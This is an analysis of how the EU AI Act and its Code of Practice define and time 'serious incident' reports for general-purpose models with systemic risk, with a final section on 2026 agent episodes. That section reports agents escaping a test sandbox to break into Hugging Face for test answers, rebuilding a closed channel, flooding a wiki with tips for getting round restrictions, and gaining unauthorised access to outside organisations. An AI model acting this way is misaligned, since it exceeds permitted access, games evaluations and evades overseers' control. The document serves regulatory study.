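# How "serious incident" should be defined and reported for EU general-purpose AI models with systemic risk

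## What the AI Act requires and what it leaves undefined

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning working applications such as a hiring tool or a chatbot. A separate chapter concerns general-purpose AI models, typically large language models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and underlie many of those applications. The strictest rules in that chapter apply to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A provider is the company or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. These providers must report "serious incidents" to the authorities. Companies, civil-society groups, safety researchers and the European Commission disagree about which events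 count as serious incidents and how quickly providers must report them.

### The duty on model providers

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of their "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects on areas such as public health, safety and fundamental rights. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations). According to the European Commission's published Q&A, a provider may contest this presumption with evidence about the model's capabilities, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

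The AI Office, a body inside the Commission, supervises these providers. Article 55(1) requires them to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Point (c), reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, also requires them to keep track of, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures to address them". They must report "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities.

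The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but doesn't set a number of days. Deadlines of two to fifteen days appear only in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025 that providers may follow to show compliance. In November 2025 the Commission also published a reporting template for these models. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary on the template by the law firm act legal, the Commission wants providers to record information continuously, because evidence of what led to an incident is often gone by the time anyone notices it. The Commission also said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

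Providers have owed this duty since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission has been able to enforce it only since 2 August 2026. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list its powers. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, request mitigation or a recall, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million.

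Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission treats every version that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run as one model, so a version released under a new name in late 2026 may still fall under an older model's deadline.

### Four harms and a chain of causes

Under Article 3(49), an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" counts as serious if it leads, "directly or indirectly", to at least one of four harms. The most detailed official reading of these harms is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published for comment on 26 September 2025. Article 73 places a parallel reporting duty on providers of high-risk AI systems, those in uses that the Act lists as dangerous, such as hiring or medical devices. The draft expressly does not cover Article 55, but both articles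 rely on the same term, so the draft is good evidence of how the Commission understands the harms.

The clearest item is death or serious harm to a person's health, and one victim is enough. Under the draft, which borrows from guidance on medical devices, serious harm includes a life-threatening illness, an impairment of a bodily function, even if temporary, and a new or prolonged hospital stay. It also includes a serious psychological disease that keeps a person from significant activities of daily life. Psychological disease could matter more than the physical harms for models that hold long conversations with the public.

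The bar for critical infrastructure is much higher because the disruption must be both serious and irreversible. The draft treats a disruption as irreversible if it requires rebuilding physical infrastructure, destroys records that nobody can reliably restore, or disables a rail junction or power substation that would take years to replace. A cyberattack that blacks out a region for a day but leaves the equipment intact would therefore not qualify under this heading, although it would qualify under another if a patient died in the blackout.

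Point (c) covers "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". The legislators left out the word "serious" here, but the Commission's draft would make only infringements that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale" reportable. Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender. The Commission reasons that without a filter, the authorities would receive reports that call for no action. But the threshold of scale has no basis in the wording of point (c), and the draft does not apply it consistently. One of its examples of indirect causation is a credit-scoring system that wrongly marks a single person as unreliable, leading a lender to refuse the loan.

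The last item on the list is serious harm to property or the environment. Under the draft, property damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose, and the damage should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. Other factors are cultural value, effects on livelihoods and the permanence of the damage. The criteria for environmental harm are drawn from EU environmental law and cover the extent, duration and reversibility of the damage.

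The words "directly or indirectly" widen all four. Under the draft's counterfactual test, the incident is a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. This applies even when a human decision comes in between. If an AI system misreads a scan, and a physician relies on it and chooses the wrong treatment, the system has indirectly led to the injury. The draft counts only harm from use in line with the system's intended purpose or from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and it excludes unexpected errors by users. This limit works tolerably for a product with a stated function. But a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, and malicious use is among the systemic risks that its provider must manage, so the limit would need rewriting before anyone could apply it under Article 55.

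### A definition for systems, a duty for models

The larger difficulty is that Article 3(49) concerns an AI system, while Article 55 binds providers of models. Under the Act, a model is a component that becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. The European Commission acknowledges in its draft that the Act defines serious incidents "only in relation to AI systems". Parliament and the Council did not fix this when they amended the Act in July 2026 through a package known as the Digital Omnibus. The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), narrows the definition of a "safety component" in Article 3 and adds definitions of two classes of smaller company, but it leaves point (49) and Article 55 unchanged. Three readings of the duty remain open.

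On the most literal reading, the definition applies as it stands, so a model provider reports when a system built on its model malfunctions and one of the four harms follows. The wording of other definitions supports this reading. "Placing on the market", for instance, covers the first supply of "an AI system or a general-purpose AI model", as the annotations in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* show. Article 3(49) mentions only AI systems, and legislators presumably left out models deliberately.

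The literal reading also covers more than one might expect, because a model becomes a system with little added to it. The European Commission considers that even an AI agent, which acts on its surroundings through software tools, will typically be a system, since it usually has some form of interface. The literal reading is awkward when the model worked properly and another component failed. Recital 115 in the Act's preamble would probably exclude most of these cases, because it ties the duty to incidents that the development or use of the model causes.

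In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission reads "model" where the definition has "system", so that the definition covers any incident or malfunctioning of a general-purpose model that directly or indirectly results in one of the four harms. A good argument for this reading is that a duty on model providers should depend on what their models do, whereas the literal reading makes it depend on products that other companies control. The objection is that the Commission has changed a word in a definition that only Parliament and the Council can amend. The Commission concedes that its guidelines do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

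A third reading starts from the purpose of Article 55 and adapts the term to systemic risk. The Commission partly adopts this reading too. It considers that the duty covers "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure", even if none of the four harms follows. These breaches include cyberattacks and the exfiltration of a model's parameters (the numerical weights that make up the trained model), whether by a thief or by the model itself. The Commission includes them because they bear on the neighbouring duties to mitigate systemic risk and keep the model secure. This is sensible policy, since anyone who holds stolen weights can run the model without the provider's safeguards, but it is harder to justify as an interpretation of the Act. The four harms form a closed list, and the legislators covered cybersecurity in a separate point, (d), which has no reporting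 requirement.

Adapting the duty to systemic risk could also narrow it, though the Commission has kept all four harms and added security breaches. The Act describes systemic risks as ones that can spread "at scale across the value chain", so a provider might argue that a single death or one damaged building does not fit that description.

The Commission's combined definition is the working rule for providers deciding what to report now, because the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on it. If a provider challenged a fine in court, the Commission would find it easier to defend replacing "system" with "model" than adding security breaches, because only the second change adds to the legislators' list of harms.

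### Article 73 and its postponement

The Act is much more exact about high-risk AI systems. Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products, in the country where it occurred. The provider must report immediately, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit falls to 10 days for a death, and to two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

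The Omnibus changed who receives the report when the same company or corporate group develops both the general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it. Under the new Article 75(1a), the report goes to the AI Office, with the same deadlines. Exceptions include products covered by EU product-safety law, such as medical devices.

Article 73 formally applies from 2 August 2026, but no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply, so until then the duty covers no systems. Those rules are in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which the Omnibus postponed to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, lawmakers gave late technical standards and late national authorities as the reason. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so its date did not change.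 The Act doesn't state outright that the duty has no effect before the classification rules apply, but the amended Article 111(2) suggests the same. It brings high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

The guidance is late as well. The European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commission's guidance on incident reporting*, open until 7 November 2025, asked for practical examples and points that needed clarification. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, released after the Omnibus was adopted that summer, reported that the Commission had not yet published the final version.

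### A death after a triage error

Suppose a software firm builds a triage tool for emergency departments on another company's general-purpose model with systemic risk. The tool rates a patient with chest pain as safe to wait, a nurse follows the rating, and the patient dies. The Act lists emergency triage among its high-risk uses. The tool still indirectly caused the death, even though the nurse made the decision.

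| | Software firm | Model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Article 73 | Article 55(1)(c) |
| Report goes to | Market surveillance authority of the country where the patient died | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | Immediately, at most 10 days after becoming aware | Without undue delay; 10 days for those who follow the Code |
| Duty applies | In practice from 2 December 2027 | Since 2 August 2025 |

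Once the high-risk rules apply, the hospital must immediately inform the software firm (within 24 hours, under the European Commission's draft) and then the authority. If the hospital cannot reach the firm, it takes over the firm's reporting duty.

Software that guides clinical decisions will often count as a medical device. When it does, Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental rights, so the firm would report the death under medical-device law instead.

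The choice of reading affects what the model provider must report. If the model received the symptoms correctly but misjudged them, the death is reportable on both the literal reading and the Commission's. If the firm's own code dropped the words "chest pain" before the text reached the model, the tool malfunctioned but the model did not. The model provider then has nothing to report on the Commission's reading, but on the literal reading it might still have to report the death, unless Recital 115 excuses it.

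If the patient had died in December 2026, only the model provider would have had to report the death under the AI Act, and only if its model was not covered by the grace period for older models. The provider is also the company furthest removed from the patient's care, and neither Article 55 nor Article 73 requires the hospital or the software firm to tell it about the death.

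## The Code of Practice and the dispute over scope and deadlines

The ten-day limit for reporting the patient's death comes from the Code of Practice. Independent experts, selected by the AI Office as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, wrote the Code between late 2024 and July 2025. They revised each draft after comments from companies, academics and civil-society groups. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second.

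The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a provider that does not sign the Code may show compliance by other appropriate means. Such a provider has no fixed reporting deadline, but it would have to persuade the AI Office that it had reported without undue delay. The Code is not law for signatories either. It states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, and missing one of its deadlines does not automatically breach the Act. But the Commission could cite a missed deadline as evidence of undue delay, and it must take commitments made in a code into account when setting a fine under Article 101 of the Act.

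### How the commitment changed

The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). Its commitment covered serious incidents, but a measure under it also mentioned near misses, events that could have caused a reportable harm but did not. Respondents liked the commitment but asked what counted as a serious incident and how they should identify and report one. The chairs tried to answer these questions in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published on 19 December.

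The December draft used the Act's definition "in the absence of other AI Office guidance". Signatories were to concentrate on incidents that were "more feasible to identify", namely deaths and injuries, disruptions of critical infrastructure, and damage to property or the environment. This list left out infringements of fundamental rights. The draft didn't exempt them, so signatories would still have had to report any they came across, but they would not have had to look very hard for them.

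Signatories would have investigated "any suspicion" that their model was directly or indirectly involved, and reported the incident "if the suspicion is confirmed". The draft set no deadline in days. The acceptable delay depended on how serious the incident was, whether it was ongoing, and whether the AI Office or others could respond to it. A report would have covered the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the root cause and the provider's response. Signatories would have kept their records for at least 12 months. The draft only "encouraged" them to report near misses.

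In March 2025 the third draft extended the commitment to "the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release, and added near misses to the duty. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft asked the drafters to remove the obligation to "keep track of, document, and report" near misses. The company's German subsidiary sent the paper to the economy ministry in Berlin on 8 April 2025, according to the German parliament's lobby register (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2025).

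The final text came out on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the date set in the Act and three weeks before the duty took effect. Incident reporting is Commitment 9 in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. Unlike the December draft, it sets fixed deadlines, covers all four of the Act's harms without favouring those that are easier to find, and includes cybersecurity breaches. Signatories must now report when they "establish or suspect with reasonable likelihood" that their model caused the harm, so they can no longer wait to confirm a suspicion.

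### Commitment 9, measure by measure

Measure 9.1 requires signatories to look for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. The December draft listed such sources only as examples of what a signatory "may" use. Signatories must also consider the monitoring methods that the Code lists for models already on the market, and they must make it easier for others, including users and companies that build on the model, to report incidents.

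Under Measure 9.2, a complete report contains nine items. The first seven are:

- the start and end dates
- the harm and the people affected
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the material that shows the model's involvement
- what the provider has done or plans to do
- what it recommends that the authorities do

The eighth is a root cause analysis, which describes the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The last is any pattern in the provider's monitoring data that may be connected to the incident, and this can include data on near misses. Signatories provide this "to the best of their knowledge" and note what they do not yet know. The level of detail depends on the severity of the incident.

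Measure 9.3 sets the deadlines, most of which match those in Article 73. The initial report has to include only the first seven items, so a provider can report before it knows why its model failed.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report under the Code | Limit under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No such category |
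| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
| Infringement of obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 if widespread |

These deadlines are outer limits, since the commitment still requires signatories to report without undue delay. They also allow for unspecified "exceptional circumstances". After the initial report, a signatory sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. If several similar incidents occur within the reporting period, the signatory may cover them in the report on the first.

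Suppose a newspaper reports on 1 March that a man died after following a chatbot's advice on mixing medicines. The provider of the underlying model finds the conversation on 4 March and concludes that the advice probably contributed to his death. Its initial report is due by 14 March. If it reports that day, the first update is due by 11 April. If it resolves the incident on 1 June, the final report is due by 31 July, five months after the newspaper story.

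An incident counts as resolved when the signatory has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The Code sets no deadline for this work, so a signatory that never finishes it never has to submit a final report, although it must keep sending updates.

Measure 9.4 requires signatories to keep their records for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. This is a clear improvement on 12 months, because harm from a model may be discovered long after the event.

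### Security breaches outside the four harms

The five-day category, like the Commission's guidelines, covers breaches that cause none of the Act's four harms. The Code's definition of "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" includes access to the weights by the model itself or an unauthorised person, even if neither copies them.

The Commission published its guidelines eight days after the Code. The category rests on these two documents, which support each other, but neither is binding.

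A signatory could use the Code's own glossary to argue that it has to report a breach only if one of the four harms follows. Under the glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation of a term that the Act defines, and the Act defines "serious incident". On this reading, the five-day limit would still have some effect, because a report of a breach that caused serious damage to property would be due in five days instead of 15. However, signatories accept in the Code's recitals that its terms should serve the assessment and mitigation of systemic risk, and that they should follow AI Office guidance on the Act. The AI Office will presumably expect reports of breaches that cause none of these harms, but a provider willing to go to court would have a respectable case.

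The guidelines and the Code differ on which breaches they cover. The guidelines refer to breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", which most naturally describes an attack on the provider. The Code refers to breaches that the model's involvement "led to". This wording fits a model breaking into another organisation's network better than it fits a thief copying the weights, although the Code's definition of exfiltration clearly includes such theft. A provider whose AI agent attacks an outside company therefore has a firmer duty to report under the Code than under the guidelines.

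### What companies objected to

Industry's campaign against the drafts mainly targeted provisions other than incident reporting. Google's *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, two pages on the second draft, objects to the copyright rules, outside risk assessments and disclosure requirements, and does not mention incidents. Microsoft's summary of its views on that draft, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, does not discuss the incident-reporting commitment either. *EU's GPAI Code* (2024), from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade body, complains that the drafters revived ideas legislators had already rejected, such as mandatory third-party assessment. *Positionpaper on the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from the German internet industry association eco, says a five-working-day deadline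 for submitting an assessment of the provider's safety framework is impractical, but does not mention serious incidents.

Other complaints were too general to show a position on the incident rules. Twelve digital associations called the third draft's reporting obligations too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. When Google announced it would sign the final Code, its main worries were copyright, trade secrets and slow approvals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Sign EU AI Code, Warns of Competitiveness Risks* (2025).

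Two papers, Microsoft's on the third draft and *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, did ask for changes to the incident commitment. The second is a joint submission by model providers that does not name the companies behind it. Google's German subsidiary sent it to the digital ministry on 25 February 2025, according to the Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025).

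Microsoft wanted the reporting duty to cover only "confirmed" serious incidents. It argued that a duty to report near misses was unclear in scope, went beyond the Act and would divert staff from responding to real incidents. The drafters largely agreed, and the final Code does not require a provider to report a near miss on its own, only to include relevant data on near misses when reporting a serious incident.

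The Code does not narrow the duty in the same way for fundamental rights. In their joint paper, the providers argued that large-scale discrimination should not be on the Code's list of systemic risks, because it depends heavily on how others deploy a model and is hard to measure in the model itself. The same reasoning would favour leaving the companies that build the systems to report rights incidents. But the Act lists rights infringements among the four harms, and a voluntary code cannot remove one of them. The Code also does not limit the category to large-scale infringements, an idea the Commission raised later. A single discriminatory loan refusal could therefore trigger a report if a model contributed to it.

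### Suspicion or proof

The providers' joint paper proposed a small change to the December draft, under which signatories would investigate "a reasonable suspicion" of their model's involvement instead of "any suspicion". It kept the rule that they would report only confirmed suspicions. The final text uses a similar phrase, but a reasonable suspicion now obliges the provider to report, not just to investigate as the companies had proposed. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by the Dutch responsible-AI organisation ALLAI, likewise describes the reporting duty as covering disruptions that a model is "reasonably suspected" of causing.

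The lower threshold is the better choice for models. A hospital, bank or software firm may hold the evidence and have no duty to share it. If the provider could wait for proof, it might never have to report, even though the AI Office could have obtained the missing records. The burden is moderate because the initial report doesn't require a root cause analysis and the provider can correct it later. The danger is that providers will file too many weak reports. Chatbots have so many users that some will die or fall ill soon after a conversation for unrelated reasons. The words "with reasonable likelihood" should exclude these cases, since timing alone does not make it likely that the model contributed.

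Under Measure 9.3, a suspicion is enough to create the duty to report, but the reporting deadline runs from when the signatory becomes "aware of the involvement of their model". A company could argue that it was not aware while it only suspected involvement. This would let every provider wait for proof, and the words about suspicion would have no effect. It makes more sense to start counting when the provider has enough evidence to consider its model's involvement reasonably likely.

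Even so, the Code's reporting period can start late. Under Article 73, the outer limit runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, but a signatory to the Code may know about a death for weeks before it connects the death to its model. The duty to monitor media reports and other sources reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### Deadlines, duplicate reports and secrecy

Neither Microsoft's paper on the third draft nor the joint paper proposed a different number of days for incident reports. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* credits the commitment with giving regulators "real-time visibility" into risks, which is too generous for a system with limits of up to 15 days. When the Code was written, EU data-protection law gave companies 72 hours to report a personal-data breach, and NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, required an early warning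 within 24 hours of a significant incident. The Code's five days is a long time if someone has stolen the weights of a dangerous model, since every copy makes recovery harder. But a NIS2 early warning contains much less than the seven items in the Code's initial report. A one-day alert, with the current report still due at five days, would have given the AI Office a chance to act without asking companies to guess at the details.

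If hackers steal both model weights and customer data in one attack, a provider covered by NIS2 may have to notify a cybersecurity authority, a data-protection authority and the AI Office, each with its own deadline. The December draft let a signatory that had already reported an incident under another framework, "such as NIS2", submit that report instead. Commitment 9 of the final text no longer includes this option, even though the providers had complained in their joint paper about redundant reporting across the Code. Requiring a separate report makes sense because a cybersecurity notice need not explain what the model did or which safeguards failed. But the drafters could have let companies reuse the parts that overlap.

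Throughout the drafting, the companies warned that disclosure could expose trade secrets and create security risks, though they were mostly objecting to technical documentation and outside testing. Under the final Code, the AI Office must treat incident reports as confidential under Article 78 of the Act, and signatories may redact what other EU law requires them to withhold. Some providers must publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, but not of their incident reports. Keeping incident reports private protects the companies and probably makes them more candid with the regulator, but other developers and outside researchers may never hear about failures they could have learned from.

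Helping outsiders to report incidents became mandatory, but the requirement is weak. In the December draft, helping users and business customers to report incidents was one of several methods signatories could choose. In its summary on that draft, Microsoft said that receiving and investigating reports from companies that build or use AI systems "would suffice" for monitoring a model after release. The final text goes further by including users and other third parties. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes this as a duty to let them report "through clear channels". But Measure 9.1 only requires signatories to inform people of direct channels "if available". A company without such a channel does not have to create one under this measure and may refer people to the AI Office instead.

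### The Commission's template

The providers' last request concerned any reporting templates that the AI Office might issue. In the December draft, signatories promised to follow these templates, but the companies wanted to promise only to consider them, since they could not review them in advance. Commitment 9 contains neither promise. When the Commission published its template in November 2025, it said that the form would promote consistent and transparent reporting, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*. A signatory can satisfy Commitment 9 without the form if its report contains the same information, but using the form is the easiest way to avoid a dispute over missing information.

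The assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing first appeared in the December draft. It is also in the final Code's recitals, and the Commission repeated it with the template. It matters more now that providers have to report on suspicion, because a company's lawyers might otherwise advise it not to report until it is sure. But the assurance covers only the act of reporting. Nothing in the Code prevents the AI Office from investigating a provider because of facts in its report, such as a failed safeguard described in a root cause analysis.

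## The 2026 agent incidents and whether they had to be reported

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic acted on outside organisations' systems in four separate episodes. These were the first real test of the reporting duty, and the Commission's template had been available for several months by then.

| Event | When it happened | When it became public | Formal report to the AI Office | Known harm |
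|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI | Yes, by 26 August | Break-in at a company, with effects on EU customers |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | Spring | 4 September, by researchers; 5 September, by OpenAI | Probably, by 7 September | Unwanted posts on a dormant site |
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | May | 11 September, by researchers | None by 18 September | None confirmed |
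| Three organisations (Anthropic) | Summer | By 31 July, by Anthropic | None confirmed | Unauthorised access |

### What the agents did

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes an OpenAI test of the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased one, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. They escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test.

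OpenAI has said that it learned of the problem only after Hugging Face disclosed it, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). But *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by Küsters, describes earlier signs of trouble, based on a talk that two OpenAI employees gave in August. The agents had been sharing methods through one of the company's internal software tools. OpenAI closed that channel, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days.

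The German case involved a similar exchange on somebody else's website. Thousands of OpenAI agents took over DSEwiki, a site for programmers that anyone can edit, and left about 18,000 messages there. They swapped answers to test questions and tips for getting around their restrictions, according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). Reuters journalist Satter reported that OpenAI officials had known about the episode for weeks before the company confirmed it.

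Sources disagree on whether OpenAI reported the wiki episode to the AI Office. On 7 September the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that "we have indeed received an incident report", but would not say when it arrived. Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* and Fortune (2026) both took this to mean a report on the wiki. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states that OpenAI did not report it. Regnier does not name the incident in the quoted words, so he could have meant the report on Hugging Face. The Reuters version is more likely because he was answering questions about the wiki, but the outlets that support it were all covering the same statement.

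Independent researchers alleged that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, and had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation about the flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the episode and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

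Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. No public evidence establishes that it filed a formal incident report. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews story reporting that both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, which the Office found insufficient. Anthropic might argue that its documents amounted to a report, because Article 55 prescribes no form. But a company that describes a disclosure as voluntary does not thereby accept that it had a duty to report.

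### Four harms, no clear match

None of the four episodes clearly led to a harm on the Act's list. Fischer and Presta (2026) check the most serious one, the Hugging Face attack, against that list in *AI Goes Off Script*. Nobody died or was injured, the attack did not disrupt critical infrastructure, and they see no infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property.

A break-in that copies data but leaves the servers usable would not count as serious property damage under the Commission's draft guidance, and Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited.

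The rights argument is somewhat stronger. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, and the breach affected customers there. If the agents obtained customers' personal data, someone may have infringed EU data-protection law. But a company doesn't break that law merely by being hacked. The AI Office would have to show that Hugging Face had inadequate security, or that OpenAI was legally responsible for data its agents took without its knowledge. It would also have to show that the interference was large-scale, as the draft requires.

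The same analysis applies to the three organisations in Anthropic's case, where the answer depends on what the model reached and did there. The wiki is easier to decide, since the site was dormant and people can delete posts. Even the researchers' account of the RubyGems incident describes an attempt but no actual harm.

### The Code's answer

The answer under the Code is different for Hugging Face. A break-in at another company is a very clear example of the serious cybersecurity breaches in the Code's five-day category. OpenAI, which has signed the Code, could still have disputed this classification based on the Code's glossary, but it avoided that argument by reporting the incident.

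This split helps explain a confusion in the commentary. The subtitle of *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) describes the Hugging Face incident as reportable and warns that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta nevertheless link to the article to support their point that the Act's definition arguably would not cover the attack. They may well be right about the definition, but it would be a mistake to cite the article for the conclusion that OpenAI had no duty to report. An incident can fall outside the four harms and still be reportable if the Commission is right to include cybersecurity breaches.

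Anthropic's case also belongs in the five-day category if the access was serious enough. That is easier to argue because three separate organisations were involved, although a brief intrusion with no consequences might not qualify.

The wiki incident does not fit the category of a security breach, because the agents posted on a site that was open to everyone. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that there is no obvious deadline for reporting unintended model behaviour that has no concrete consequence. This is odd, because a regulator could probably learn more about loss of control from thousands of agents trading tips on how to escape their restrictions than from many ordinary data breaches.

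Whether the RubyGems incident had to be reported depends on disputed facts. If the agents only fetched public information, there was nothing to report. If they tried to exploit the flaw and failed, the incident was a near miss and did not need a report of its own. Only a successful intrusion would put it in the five-day category.

### Did anyone miss a deadline?

The Code's deadline for an initial report on the Hugging Face attack depends on when OpenAI connected the attack to its models. If it did so on 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack, the report was due by 21 July. If it did so only on 21 July, when it acknowledged its role, the report was due by 26 July. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* shows that the AI Office had been notified by 26 August, but not whether OpenAI met the deadline. A deadline missed in July would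 predate the Commission's enforcement powers.

Anthropic had made its public disclosure by 31 July, so its initial report was due by 5 August if the five-day category applied. No report has been confirmed. If Anthropic did not file one, it either missed the deadline or concluded that it had no duty to report.

If OpenAI first learned of the alleged RubyGems attack from the researchers on 11 September, and their account made a breach reasonably likely, a report was due by 16 September. The Commission had received none when Euractiv published its story two days later. OpenAI would presumably answer that it had looked into the allegation and could not confirm it. That answer is adequate only if the remaining evidence did not support a reasonable suspicion.

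The wiki episode is the hardest to judge, because it probably had no deadline under the Code and Regnier withheld the date the report arrived. OpenAI's officials knew about the episode for weeks, so a report that arrived in early September would have been late under a five-day limit and possibly under a 15-day one.

Outsiders made three of the four episodes public before the developer did. The Code's deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time to report than one that watches its agents closely. The Commission's Scientific Panel of independent experts has raised the concern that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews story.

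### The research exemption

All of this assumes that the Act applied to the models. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on AI systems and models before they are placed on the market or put into service. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and Anthropic's model was also being tested.

Küsters concludes that the Hugging Face breach probably falls outside the reporting duty, both because of this exemption and because Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, agrees. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as put into service. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, adds that the Act's definition of a general-purpose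 model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

The Commission disagrees, at least about models that escape from testing. One of its officials told Euronews that "we won't enforce in the testing phase", but said the Act becomes enforceable once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is a good argument for regulating these tests, but the Commission's reading of the Act is weak, because the model rules depend on whether a provider has supplied a model in the EU, and breaking into a company with EU customers does not count as supplying one.

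The Commission also told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies that models they never release may still fall under the Act. Recital 97 in the preamble gives this some support, because it excuses a provider's purely internal use of its own model only where that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. Still, if every internal test counted as placement on the market, the exemption for testing would have almost no effect.

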